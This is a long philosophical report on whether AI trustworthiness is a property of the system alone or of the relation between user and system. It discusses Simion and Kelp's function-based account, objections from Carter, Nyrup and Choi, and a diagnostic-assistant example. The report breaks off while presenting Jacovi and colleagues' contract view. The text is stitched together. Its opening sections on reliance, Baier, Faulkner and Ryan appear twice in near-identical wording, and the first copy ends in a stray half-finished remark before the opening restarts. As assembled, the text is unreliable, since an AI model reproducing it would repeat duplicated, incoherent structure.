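# Trust in AI as an ongoing relation between user and system, and the view that trustworthiness lies in the system alone

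## What trust and trustworthiness mean, and two senses of "internalist"

Debates about trust in AI concern when people are right to act on the outputs of systems they cannot fully check. Philosophers disagree about whether this depends on the system alone or on the relation between system and user. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, describe trustworthiness as "a property intrinsic to the trustee". On this system-internal account, finding out whether a system deserves trust means examining the system. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, give a relational account. They define epistemic trustworthiness, the kind that matters when people form beliefs from a system's outputs, as "a property of the user-system relation". On their definition, a system could deserve one user's trust and not another's,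 because only one of them has adequate grounds for relying on its outputs, checking them or contesting them.

An imagined case helps distinguish trust from trustworthiness. A general practitioner photographs a patient's mole and types in a short history. A diagnostic assistant returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a recommendation about referral and a few lines of explanation. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, counts similar tools, medical classifiers that diagnose disease from X-ray and MRI images, among the familiar cases in which people base beliefs on AI. The manufacturer updates the assistant several times a year, usually without changing how the screen looks. The doctor, who has a full waiting room, has to decide whether she should trust it.

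### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. This takes less confidence than one might suppose. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry reports, holds that a person who relies on an event only needs to plan around its happening, and may have doubts about it all the while. So a doctor who half suspects the assistant of being wrong, and sends the patient home on its recommendation anyway, has relied on it. Reliance is something she does. Reliability is something the assistant has, to a greater or lesser degree. (Durán and Pozzi use "reliance" for both, which is a pity, since much of the dispute is about how the one should answer to the other.)

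Most philosophers think that trust is reliance with something added. The main reason comes from Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper drew moral philosophers to the subject: someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but a friend who passes on a secret betrays the person who confided it. Baier's examples of reliance without trust, which Simpson (2023) takes up in *The Value of Trust*, include the comedian, the advertiser and the blackmailer. A blackmailer relies on the victim's fear, so if the victim goes to the police, the plan has failed but the blackmailer has not been betrayed.

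We can rely on people in the same way we rely on things, as the blackmailer shows. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner imagines arriving at work without keys and trusting that a colleague will be there to open the door, because the colleague always comes in early. If the colleague is late that morning, it isn't a betrayal. Faulkner calls this the predictive sense of trust. People trust ice in this sense when they rely on it and believe it will hold their weight. The doctor can trust her assistant in this way too.

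Baier's test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting the teenager to abuse the privilege, in the hope that the gesture will encourage more responsible behaviour. If it doesn't, they are probably disappointed rather than betrayed. Most philosophers still accept that the test picks out something real, but they disagree about what it is. Baier holds that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us. Critics point out that we trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. For Margaret Urban Walker, what distinguishes trust is a normative expectation that people will act as they should, over and above a prediction that they will. Katherine Hawley holds that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will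 do it, whatever their motive. Other accounts include one that treats trust as not questioning the thing relied on. Simpson calls the search for a single attitude "a hunting of the snark", and doubts that there is one to find because speakers keep taking the root notion into new contexts.

If trust requires goodwill, the doctor can trust the assistant only in the predictive sense, because it has no goodwill toward her. If trust requires a commitment, someone must have made one, and the obvious candidate is the manufacturer.

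### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. Ryan's 2020 argument, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, starts from a definition of trust that covers rational, affective and normative accounts. Ryan then argues that narrow AI, a system designed for specific or limited tasks, does not fit the definition and so cannot be a trustworthy agent. The affective and normative accounts require motives or answerability to norms, which such a system lacks. The rational account, which treats trust as a kind of bet on future behaviour, seems to fit AI better, but many philosophers object that such a bet is only reliance.

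On Ryan's view, calling a diagnostic assistant untrustworthy is the same category mistake as calling it trustworthy, because both terms apply only to beings that can honor trust, such as a colleague. Ryan holds that we should speak of reliable AI instead. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that trust helps people overcome their vulnerability, but only where the trusted party responds to being trusted. The paper allows that animals and institutions might respond in this way but holds that narrow AI cannot, so people should direct their trust to those they can hold responsible.

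Both arguments are about narrow AI, and a general-purpose chatbot fits that description badly. I doubt that this helps much. 

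## What trust and trustworthiness mean, and two senses of "internalist"

People who trust an AI system act on outputs they cannot fully check. Philosophers disagree about whether the conditions that justify this depend on the system alone or also on the user. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trustworthiness as "a property intrinsic to the trustee". On that view, anyone who wants to know whether a system deserves trust should examine the system. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) defines epistemic trustworthiness, the kind that matters when people form beliefs from a system's outputs, as "a property of the user-system relation". On that definition, a system could deserve one user's trust and not another's, because only one of them has adequate grounds for relying on its outputs, checking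 them or contesting them. This report calls the first view the system-internal account and the second the relational account.

An imagined case helps to keep the two apart. A general practitioner photographs a patient's mole and types in a short history. A diagnostic assistant returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a recommendation about referral and a few lines of explanation. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, counts similar tools, medical classifiers that diagnose disease from X-ray and MRI images, among the familiar cases in which people base beliefs on AI. The manufacturer updates the assistant several times a year, usually without changing how the screen looks. The question is whether the doctor, who has a full waiting room, should trust it.

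### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. This takes less confidence than one might suppose. The philosopher Richard Holton, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry reports, holds that a person who relies on an event only needs to plan around its happening, and may have doubts about it all the while. So a doctor who half suspects the assistant of being wrong, and sends the patient home on its recommendation anyway, has relied on it. Reliance is something she does. Reliability is something the assistant has, to a greater or lesser degree. (Durán and Pozzi use "reliance" for both, which is a pity, since much of the dispute is about how the one should answer to the other.)

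Most philosophers think that trust is reliance with something added. The main reason comes from Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper drew moral philosophers to the subject. It is that someone who trusts risks betrayal, or at least a let-down, while someone who merely relies risks disappointment. For example, a friend who passes on a secret betrays the person who confided it, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints its owner. Baier's examples of reliance without trust, which Simpson (2023) takes up in *The Value of Trust*, include the comedian, the advertiser and the blackmailer. A blackmailer relies on the victim's fear, but can hardly complain of betrayal if the victim goes to the police.

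As the blackmailer shows, the distinction is not between people and things. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, imagines arriving at work without keys and trusting that a colleague will open the door, because the colleague always comes in early. If the colleague is late that morning, it is not a betrayal. Faulkner calls this the predictive sense of trust, the sense in which people trust ice to hold their weight. They rely on the ice and believe that it will hold. The doctor can trust her assistant in this way too.

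Baier's test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting the teenager to abuse the privilege, in the hope that the gesture will encourage more responsible behaviour. If it doesn't, they will be disappointed, but it is doubtful that they can claim betrayal. Most philosophers still accept that the test picks out something real, but they disagree about what it is. For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us. Critics reply that we trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Margaret Urban Walker argues that the extra ingredient is a normative expectation that people will act as they should, over and above a prediction that they will. For Katherine Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do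 it and will do it, whatever their motive. Other accounts include one on which trust means not questioning the thing relied on. Simpson calls the search "a hunting of the snark" and doubts that there is a single attitude to find, since speakers keep extending the root notion to new contexts.

If trust requires goodwill, the doctor can trust the assistant only in the predictive sense, because it has no goodwill toward her. If trust requires a commitment, somebody must have made one, and the obvious candidate is the manufacturer.

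### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers conclude that talk of trusting AI is a mistake. Ryan's 2020 argument, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, starts from a definition of trust that includes rational, affective and normative accounts. Ryan argues that narrow AI, a system designed for specific or limited tasks, does not fit this definition and so cannot be a trustworthy agent. The affective and normative accounts require motives, or answerability to norms, which such a system lacks. Narrow AI seems to fit the rational account better, since that account treats trust as a kind of bet on future behaviour, but many philosophers already object that such a bet is only reliance.

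On Ryan's view, calling a diagnostic assistant untrustworthy is the same category mistake as calling it trustworthy, because both words apply only to beings that could honour someone's trust, as even an untrustworthy colleague could have done. We should speak of reliable AI instead. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that trust serves to help people overcome their vulnerability, but can do so only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. Animals and institutions might be able to respond in this way, but narrow AI cannot, so people should direct their trust to those they can hold responsible.

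Both arguments are about narrow AI, a description that fits general-purpose chatbots poorly. But breadth alone does not answer the objection, because a system that can discuss law, medicine and football may still not care about any of its users. It is harder to say whether a language model "responds" to trust when it answers more carefully after being told that a life is at stake. The answer depends largely on what counts as responding.

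Defenders of the term "trustworthy AI" reply that it covers more than "reliable" does. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and accuracy falls under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. Others concern human oversight, privacy, transparency and discrimination. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial traits with about 95% accuracy. Even if that figure is right, a judge who imprisoned people for their facial traits would gravely wrong them. The defenders concede that trusting a machine differs from trusting a person, and propose two notions of trust with a common core. In both, the truster is vulnerable, needs the trusted party to be reliable, and wants some assurance beyond a good record. A person's goodwill or moral obligation provides that assurance, whereas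 in an AI system it has to come from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy.

This is a good reason to want a wider word than "reliable", but a weaker reason to choose "trustworthy". A sceptic can answer that people impose fairness and oversight on a system, and that the doctor might well feel betrayed by the company, rather than by the assistant, if an update quietly made the assistant worse. Ordinary speech gives the defenders some support. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people treat AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to treat them that way.

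The main dispute remains whether we use the word "trust" or "reliance". The doctor still needs to know what makes her reliance well founded, and whether that depends on the assistant alone. Karnatak and colleagues state their relational account in terms of warranted reliance.

### Trustworthiness, and for whom

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whatever makes that attitude deserved. One often exists without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, whom a court found guilty of fraud after she had practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is well-grounded when the person trusted is trustworthy, and justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. A patient who came to Alemi through the usual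 channels may have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. People can also fail to trust someone trustworthy, as when prejudice leads them to disbelieve speakers who deserve belief.

The same gap exists with machines. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. They observe that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot guarantee that people will trust it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever they happen to notice. For example, making a system's workings easier to interpret has had mixed effects on how much people trust it.

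Trust also has three parts, which Russell Hardin expresses as "A trusts B to do X". The doctor may trust the assistant to pick out suspicious moles but not to choose a drug dose for a child. Everyone can accept that trust is relational in this sense, since it requires somebody who trusts, and two doctors can take different attitudes to the same software.

Trustworthiness need not be relational just because trust is. A climber's confidence in a rope is a relation between climber and rope, but the load at which the rope snaps is a property of the rope. Defenders of the system-internal account think trustworthiness is like that breaking load. Their opponents think it is more like the safety of penicillin, which depends on the patient as well as the drug.

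The system-internal account can accept that trustworthiness is relative in some ways, which narrows the disagreement. Accuracy is always accuracy at some task, so the account can accommodate X, the task in Hardin's formula. It can also accommodate differences between patients. If the assistant does worse on dark skin than on light, that is a fact about how it performs under given conditions, and a thorough examination would reveal it. The disagreement is about A, the person who trusts. Suppose that this particular doctor cannot tell a well-supported recommendation from a guess, or has no way to challenge a recommendation. The two views differ on whether the assistant is then less trustworthy or she is just badly placed to use a trustworthy assistant.

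Definitions will not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly uses "trustworthy" in a thin sense, in which someone is trustworthy for me if and only if I can trust them. This makes A true by definition. But the encyclopedia also describes what Nancy Nyquist Potter calls full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy towards everyone, which belongs to the trusted party's character. *Update Opacity* (2026) cites a 2022 specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that defines trustworthiness as an ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The system has the ability, but other people have the expectations and presumably do the verifying. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) attribute trustworthiness to a wider network in which human agents still play a fundamental role.

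### Two senses of "internalist"

"Internalist" describes the system-internal account, which places trustworthiness inside the system, but defenders of the account do not seem to have adopted the label; Durán and Pozzi write "intrinsic". The label can also cause confusion, because epistemologists already use it for something else.

In epistemology, internalism is a view about the believer. It holds that a person's trust is justified only if the reasons that justify it are available to that person. Hardin writes in this spirit when he describes the rational truster as making a rough estimate of someone's trustworthiness and correcting it as evidence comes in. Externalists deny that the reasons must be available. The best-known externalists, the reliabilists, hold that trust is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the truster is unaware that the process is reliable. One difficulty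 for internalism is that people pick up on body language and long histories that they could never spell out. Externalism, in turn, fits poorly with our expectation that people be able to back up their trust when a great deal is at stake.

Suppose the current version of the doctor's assistant is right about 94 moles in 100 in practices like hers, but she has never seen this figure or anything like it. She reads the recommendation and comes to believe that the mole is harmless. An "internalist" who thinks trustworthiness is internal to the system would call the assistant trustworthy, provided 94 in 100 is good enough. If "internalist" instead means someone who thinks justification is internal to the believer, an internalist would call her belief unjustified, since she has no reason to offer for it.

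People who locate trustworthiness in the system are internalists about trustworthiness but tend to be externalists about the user's belief, because a system's reliability can justify that belief even if the user is unaware of it. In computational reliabilism, which Durán and Pozzi present as the main rival to demands for transparency, an algorithm may be opaque, and belief in its outputs rests on indicators of reliability, such as technical robustness and fit with established scientific practice. Karnatak and colleagues, who take the relational view, require the user to have adequate grounds, which is close to epistemic internalism.

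The crossing is a tendency, not a logical requirement. An advocate of transparency might agree that trustworthiness belongs to the system and still insist that the doctor is justified only once she understands how the assistant reached its verdict. Someone could also combine a relational account with epistemic externalism. The doctor's justification would then depend on whether her way of working with the assistant actually catches its errors, even if she could not explain how.

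## The view that trustworthiness lies in the system's own properties

Official accounts of trustworthy AI usually list properties that a system should have. The best-known list is in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group. Its seven requirements cover accuracy, privacy, human oversight, a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, and accountability for what the system does. In July 2020 the group turned them into a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess their own systems.

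The manufacturer of the doctor's diagnostic assistant could work through most of that checklist before selling any copies. A few items refer to users, such as the requirement that explanations suit the people who receive them. But the manufacturer can answer those items only for the kind of doctor it expects to buy the assistant. Its answers would be the same if this particular doctor never read the explanations, and to that extent the checklist is a test of the system's own properties.

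ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), technical report 24028, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, as does the two standards bodies' 2022 specification. The notes to the definition classify trustworthiness as an attribute of products, services, data and technology, and list reliability, security, privacy and transparency among its characteristics. Stakeholders include even people who only believe that a decision affects them.

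Taken literally, the definition of trustworthiness as meeting expectations implies that a manufacturer can make a mediocre assistant more trustworthy by persuading doctors to expect less of it. Anyone who wants trustworthiness to lie in the system would do better to define it by what stakeholders are entitled to expect rather than what they happen to expect. The philosophical version of the view, discussed below, is roughly an attempt to do this.

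Researchers often take the same approach. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, defines trustworthiness as the properties of a system that justify relying on it. These include more than correctness, since a correct program may be too slow or fragile to rely on. *Update Opacity* likewise counts reliability as only one part of trustworthiness.

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how widespread the approach is in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. They screened 235 papers containing the word "trustworthiness" from AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics, and kept the 43 that discussed it in some depth. They conclude that research often concentrates on technical attributes and neglects the social setting. Their counts don't entirely fit this conclusion. Of the characteristics on the ISO list, transparency came up in 21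 of the 43 papers, and safety and reliability in only 3 each. One would expect a field with a narrow interest in engineering to mention reliability more often. A developer can build transparency into a system, but it is hard to explain what transparency is without mentioning someone who examines the system.

### Why a list is not enough

Simion and Kelp (2023) give the most developed philosophical version of the system-internal account in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They begin by criticising accounts that define trustworthiness by a list of properties. Even a list that separated every trustworthy system from every untrustworthy one would not explain why it worked, or why it should include explainability but not transparency, for example. Without an explanation, the list may fit only the familiar systems its compilers had in mind, and people who apply it to an unfamiliar system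 may wrongly trust or distrust that system. Purves, Sturm and Madock make the same complaint about fairness, accountability and transparency in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that all three are valuable, but that nobody has explained why having them makes a system worthy of trust.

This complaint matters in practice. Suppose the next version of the assistant will be more accurate but will give poorer explanations. Accuracy and explainability are both on the list, so the list doesn't help us decide which version is more trustworthy. Mehrotra and colleagues face this problem when they discuss measurement. They see no single correct way to put scores for different characteristics on a common scale, and no ground truth about how much trustworthiness a given explainability score corresponds to.

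Simion and Kelp also complain that list-makers ignore the difference between trustworthiness and mere reliability. That seems less fair, because the European list plainly goes beyond reliability. But its compilers have not shown that they added the right things, and they would need the missing rationale to do so.

### From functions to obligations

Simion and Kelp think that accounts of trust between people are too closely modelled on human beings to provide the rationale. We can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer could be yes or no, even though the car has no goodwill or character. If trustworthiness required goodwill, the answer would always be no.

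Hawley's account, on which being trustworthy means not leaving commitments unfulfilled, looks more promising because it makes no demands on motive. An AI system makes no commitments in the ordinary sense, but perhaps its design gives it some. Simion and Kelp object with the example of a cancer-diagnosis system that cannot recognise the simplest, most common tumours because its designers never provided for them. It does everything in its design plan, so on this version of the commitment view it is as trustworthy as a system that does recognise them. If the designers added a line that made the system crash whenever it met a common tumour, crashing would count as keeping a commitment too. A self-driving car that takes on no commitments also breaks none, but nobody would call it trustworthy if it would not drive to City Hall.

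Their own account starts from the idea that anything with a function is subject to norms. A heart's function is to pump blood, so it ought to beat at a certain rate, and a heart that doesn't is malfunctioning. This "ought" comes from the heart's history and doesn't imply that hearts have desires. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so benefited the animals that had them. Simion and Kelp call a function with this kind of history etiological.

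An artefact can have two kinds of function. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker intended it to cut. It also has the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives benefited people by cutting, which helps explain why knives still exist. The two functions usually agree. Where they conflict, Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function takes priority, because a functional item should first of all do its job reliably. Designers tend to accept this too, since when they find a more reliable way for a device to do its job, they build it into the next model.

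The definition of trustworthiness follows in three steps:

1. An AI system's functions give it obligations, in the thin sense in which a heart ought to pump.
2. A system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to perform that task. The closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is with regard to the task.
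3. The plain statement "this system is trustworthy" is true in a given conversation if the system comes close enough to the maximum on the tasks that matter there.

Which tasks matter, and how close is close enough, depend on the conversation. Simion and Kelp give the example of a physician called Ann. Her patients and the people who run her hospital may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy, and may apply different standards.

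This makes trustworthiness relative to the user only in a weak sense. An airline and a weightlifter can disagree about whether a 25-kilogram suitcase is heavy and both be right, because they have different thresholds in mind, but its weight is the same for both. Similarly, two doctors may need different things from the diagnostic assistant, but how strongly it is disposed to recognise a melanoma does not depend on which of them is asking.

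Suppose the assistant's designers aimed only to reproduce the referral decisions of an average general practitioner, and succeeded. The assistant then meets its design norms perfectly but misses the melanomas that an average practitioner would miss. Diagnostic tools of this kind presumably survive because they catch dangerous moles. If so, catching them is the assistant's etiological function, and on this account the assistant is judged by that function even if its designers aimed lower. A rival that catches more of these melanomas is more trustworthy as a diagnostic assistant, although both work exactly as their designers planned.

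The account also justifies the lists. Safety, fairness and explainability belong on a list when, and because, a system needs them to do what it is for. Simion and Kelp expect the list to vary with the kind of system. People refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their credit score, so a credit-scoring system is obliged to be explainable. A diagnostic system has much less of an obligation to be explainable to patients, they argue, because laypeople would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however fully it was explained. That somewhat underrates patients, and besides, the assistant's user in the running case is a doctor, who could make good use of an explanation. Simion and Kelp could accept this and say that a tool for doctors has the function of informing doctors. Its obligations would then depend on a type of user, though still not on any individual.

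The account faces two difficulties. First, a wholly new kind of system has no history of success. The first diagnostic AI ever built had only its design function, so if its designers forgot about common tumours, the problem of bad design returns. Second, it is unclear how narrowly to describe a function. Suppose that earlier mole-checking tools caught melanomas mostly on pale skin, and survived because they did so. Their function could be to catch melanomas, or to catch melanomas on pale skin. On the narrower description, an assistant that fails on dark skin breaches no norm. The account needs the broader description to count this failure against the assistant's trustworthiness, but the history alone does not seem to settle which description is right.

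### Whether a function can oblige

*The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi's contribution to several published comments on *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, doubts that functions create obligations. Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman with a mind that inclines her to spend her life navigating vehicles. She survives because she is good at it. Navigating is what she was designed for, and it explains why she continues to exist, but in Choi's view she has no obligation to navigate. Choi asks why the software in a satellite navigation device should be any different.

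Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that having a function does not create an unconditional obligation to fulfil it. A navigation device that nobody installs in a car does nothing wrong by guiding no one, because a device ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. This is true, but it does not answer Choi, because even in an ordinary car on an ordinary road, the woman is still free to say that she would rather do something else.

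Carter (2023), though otherwise critical, offers a better reply in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. Carter thinks it would be uncharitable to object that machines cannot have obligations, because the account needs only the sense of "ought" in which a heart ought to pump blood. The woman's case then loses most of its force, because she is a person whose own wishes count against her maker's plans, whereas a navigation device has no wishes.

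The drawback of this reply is that "obligation" now means little more than a standard of working correctly, which even a corkscrew has. A thing is then trustworthy if it reliably does what it is for. Purves and colleagues would count that as a failure, because they want an account that applies to AI systems but not to mere tools. They propose that a trustworthy system must be competent, must respond to the morally relevant facts of the decision, and must come with public evidence of both.

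Kelp and Simion think tools can be trusted too. People say that they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's rusty one, and a philosopher who denies that this is trust has to explain why everyone is mistaken. Song would rather have people trust the wider network around an AI, and objects that software cannot betray anyone. Kelp and Simion reply by distinguishing a prediction that something will happen from a normative expectation that it will. If a diagnostic system ought to recognise tumours, its users have a right to expect that it will, and if betrayal means disappointing such an expectation, the system could betray them. Many readers will find this a stretched use of "betray", but the distinction still helps explain why a doctor's complaint about a faulty assistant differs from a complaint about the weather, which people can predict but have no right to expect.

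Choi's other objection concerns systems that do more than they have to. Device A has an obligation to navigate and device B has none, but B navigates just as dependably. Choi thinks B is at least as trustworthy as A, and perhaps more so, but on Simion and Kelp's account B's dependability does not count towards trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion answer that most theories of going beyond one's duty still recognise an obligation of some kind to do the extra thing. They also compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer the one with stickers, but it is not more trustworthy. This seems right about stickers, but the example is not much like Choi's, because both nurseries already have an obligation to look after children, whereas device B has no obligation to navigate.

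General-purpose chatbots make the objection more pressing than it was in 2023. Suppose nobody designed a chatbot to assess moles, but people send it photographs of moles anyway, and it is as good as the doctor's assistant. On the function account, it is not yet trustworthy for this task, because assessing moles is not one of its functions and so it has no obligation to do it well. If, after some years, people keep the chatbot partly because it is good with moles, it acquires the function and becomes trustworthy, without any change in what it does. Kelp and Simion could say that its designers gave it the very broad function of answering whatever people ask. But then it would be hard to find anything useful that was not among its functions, and the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability would rarely matter.

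The chatbot also shows that the account is not strictly internal, because two systems with identical code and behaviour could differ in trustworthiness if their histories differ. The account still treats trustworthiness as independent of the individual user, which is what matters in the dispute with the relational account.

### Functions that serve someone else

Carter's own objection starts from the kinds of function AI systems have. A tumour classifier and FaceNet, a face recognition system, have a representational function, which means they are meant to get something right about the world. But AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs, is meant to produce code that works. ChatGPT, as Carter described it in 2023, was meant to produce fluent conversation, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. YouTube's recommender system is meant to keep people watching, and Carter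 notes that this has led it to recommend a disproportionate amount of conspiratorial content.

(Carter moves rather quickly here from what developers optimised a system for to what its function is. An etiological function depends on what keeps a system in use, and people presumably kept using ChatGPT partly because its answers were often right. The recommender is the better example.)

Carter then argues that Simion and Kelp have two options. If they say that only representational functions matter to trustworthiness, AlphaCode and most other AI systems fail to qualify, and the account cannot distinguish AlphaCode from the YouTube recommender. If they say that all functions matter, a recommender that keeps people watching as well as any system could is maximally trustworthy, even if it promotes conspiracy theories. Carter calls this second result a non-starter.

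Another commentator, Nyrup, makes the same point. Nyrup argues that Simion and Kelp's view works for knives, which continue to be made because they are useful to the people who use them. But some AI systems continue to be made because they are useful to someone else, at the expense of the people who rely on them. A recommender can make money for its platform by holding the attention of viewers who would be better off sleeping. A lender may be content with a credit-scoring system that is accurate overall, even if it is much less accurate for a small minority of applicants. Such systems reliably do what they are for, yet the people who rely on them have good reason not to trust them.

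Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count. YouTube's recommender, they say, is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not one of its functions. They answer the objection that it is surely not a trustworthy recommender by comparing it to a gang member who promptly carries out the murders the boss orders. Such a person is a trustworthy gang member, however appalling the murders are. Moral norms, they hold, bear on whether and how people should use such a system, but not on how trustworthy it is.

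The reply is consistent, and it resolves Carter's dilemma as Carter states it. Once we ask what the recommender is trustworthy *for*, it is not shocking to conclude that it is trustworthy at holding attention. But the reply undermines one of Simion and Kelp's aims, which was to explain why justice, safety and the rest appear on lists of requirements. On this reply, a system has to be just only in so far as justice is part of how it fulfils its function, whereas the European expert group meant that an AI system should avoid unfair bias whether or not the survival of its type depends on it.

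Part of Nyrup's objection remains, as a variation on the running case shows. A chain of private clinics commissions a version of the assistant that sends as many patients as possible to the chain's own dermatologists. As long as most diagnostic assistants survive because they catch dangerous moles, the function account correctly implies that the clinics' version breaches the norms of its kind, whatever its designers intended. But if this kind of product spreads, and after ten years diagnostic assistants survive mainly because they bring in referrals, the account implies that bringing in referrals is now their function and that the clinics' version is trustworthy, even though patients are no better off than before.

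Nyrup proposes to fix this by deriving a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in, such as medical diagnosis, instead of from its function. Kelp and Simion reply that many artefacts play human-like roles in social practices, including the machines that replaced factory workers, and that it is implausible to hold those machines to moral norms. They also doubt that the proposal helps with the recommender, whose social function may just be to suggest things people will watch. The factory example counts against the claim that machines have moral duties, but not against the more modest idea that the practice of diagnosis, which exists for the sake of patients, determines what a diagnostic assistant ought to do, regardless of what keeps such assistants on the market.

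A defender of the system-internal account can also meet the objection without adopting Nyrup's remedy, by letting the person who trusts choose the task. The doctor should ask whether she can trust the clinics' version to refer only patients who need a referral, rather than whether it is trustworthy as a diagnostic assistant. The answer is no for every doctor who asks, because the system's dispositions determine it. But this reply gives up the claim that the system's own functions determine which obligations matter, since the doctor's purposes determine which question to ask. Nyrup's objection still holds against Simion and Kelp's theory of where the standards come from, but it is much weaker against the broader view that a system either meets a given standard or doesn't, whoever is using it.

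### The case for judging systems independently of their users

The system-internal account does not need the theory of functions. Its main attraction is that the verdict on a system does not change when the user changes. The doctor may be alert or exhausted, and her trust in the assistant may vary with her mood, but neither affects how many melanomas the assistant's software can identify in a given set of photographs. Kelp and Simion give the example of a practical joker who fills a neighbourhood with false evidence that a perfectly trustworthy person is untrustworthy. Nobody who sees that evidence ought to trust the victim, but the victim is still trustworthy, just as a statement can be true when nobody is justified in believing it.

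Without something that stays fixed in this way, some familiar mistakes would be hard to describe. When we say that people trust a chatbot too much, we are comparing their trust with how much the chatbot deserves. Mehrotra and colleagues, who are critical of a purely technical approach, still urge researchers to separate actual from perceived trustworthiness. They complain that the field keeps confusing measurements of people's trust with measurements of the properties that would warrant it. Someone who holds a relational account can also draw this distinction, by asking whether users have good grounds for their trust, but must do so separately for each user or type of user.

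The view also makes systems straightforward to compare. If two assistants assess the same thousand photographs of moles with known diagnoses, the one that misses fewer melanomas at the same rate of false alarms is better at that task. A hospital choosing between them doesn't need to know which of its doctors are sceptical of computers. If trustworthiness belonged only to each pairing of a doctor with an assistant, the hospital would have to repeat the comparison for every doctor, and the result might differ from doctor to doctor.

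The third advantage is that people can examine a system before anyone depends on it. Before release, an assistant has no users, and so no relations with users to assess, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it. Tests of accuracy, robustness and bias can inform that decision, and the developer can publish the results as a commitment, for example to an accuracy of at least 90%. After an update, testers can repeat the tests to see what has changed.

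The literature largely treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, but researchers have seldom checked whether a system has it. ISO/IEC's definition makes verifiability part of trustworthiness, yet 34 of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed did not explicitly verify or validate anything. Of the nine that did, five relied on surveys, which mainly show what people think of a system. This is a criticism of the research more than of the view, which if anything implies that researchers should test more.

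It is harder to decide what conditions to test under. On Simion and Kelp's account, a system has to perform well in normal conditions, and for the doctor's assistant these include hurried doctors, badly lit photographs and patients who forget to mention that the mole has grown. An assistant that does very well on selected images may do much worse in the doctor's surgery. A defender of the system-internal account can accept this and require tests with realistic photographs and a representative sample of doctors. The result would still be a fact about the assistant, namely how it performs when doctors like these use it. But testers would have to include users in the experiment to find this out, and if the assistant helped some doctors much more than others, the average might be a poor guide for any one of them.

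## How a user comes to be justified in trusting a system

Suppose the diagnostic assistant does well in a realistic test. It may then be trustworthy, but the general practitioner did not run the test and may never hear of it. She might trust the assistant only because its screen looks professional. Her trust is justified only if there is some connection between what the assistant is like and what she thinks of it. Theorists disagree about what that connection is.

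### Contracts, and trust that trustworthiness causes

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that a user's trust is justified only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. On their view, people trust a system in order to anticipate what it will do when something could go wrong for them. A user who faces no risk does not trust the system in this sense, even if she says on a questionnaire that she does. They conclude that experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

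The user anticipates that the system will keep a contract, meaning a stated or implied commitment such as an accuracy of at least 90%. Jacovi and colleagues take this idea from Hawley's commitment account of trust. They hold that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, so anyone who discusses it should say which one. Each of the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI can supply a contract. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract in the relevant context. The doctor's assistant could therefore be trustworthy to a contract about accuracy but not to one about privacy.

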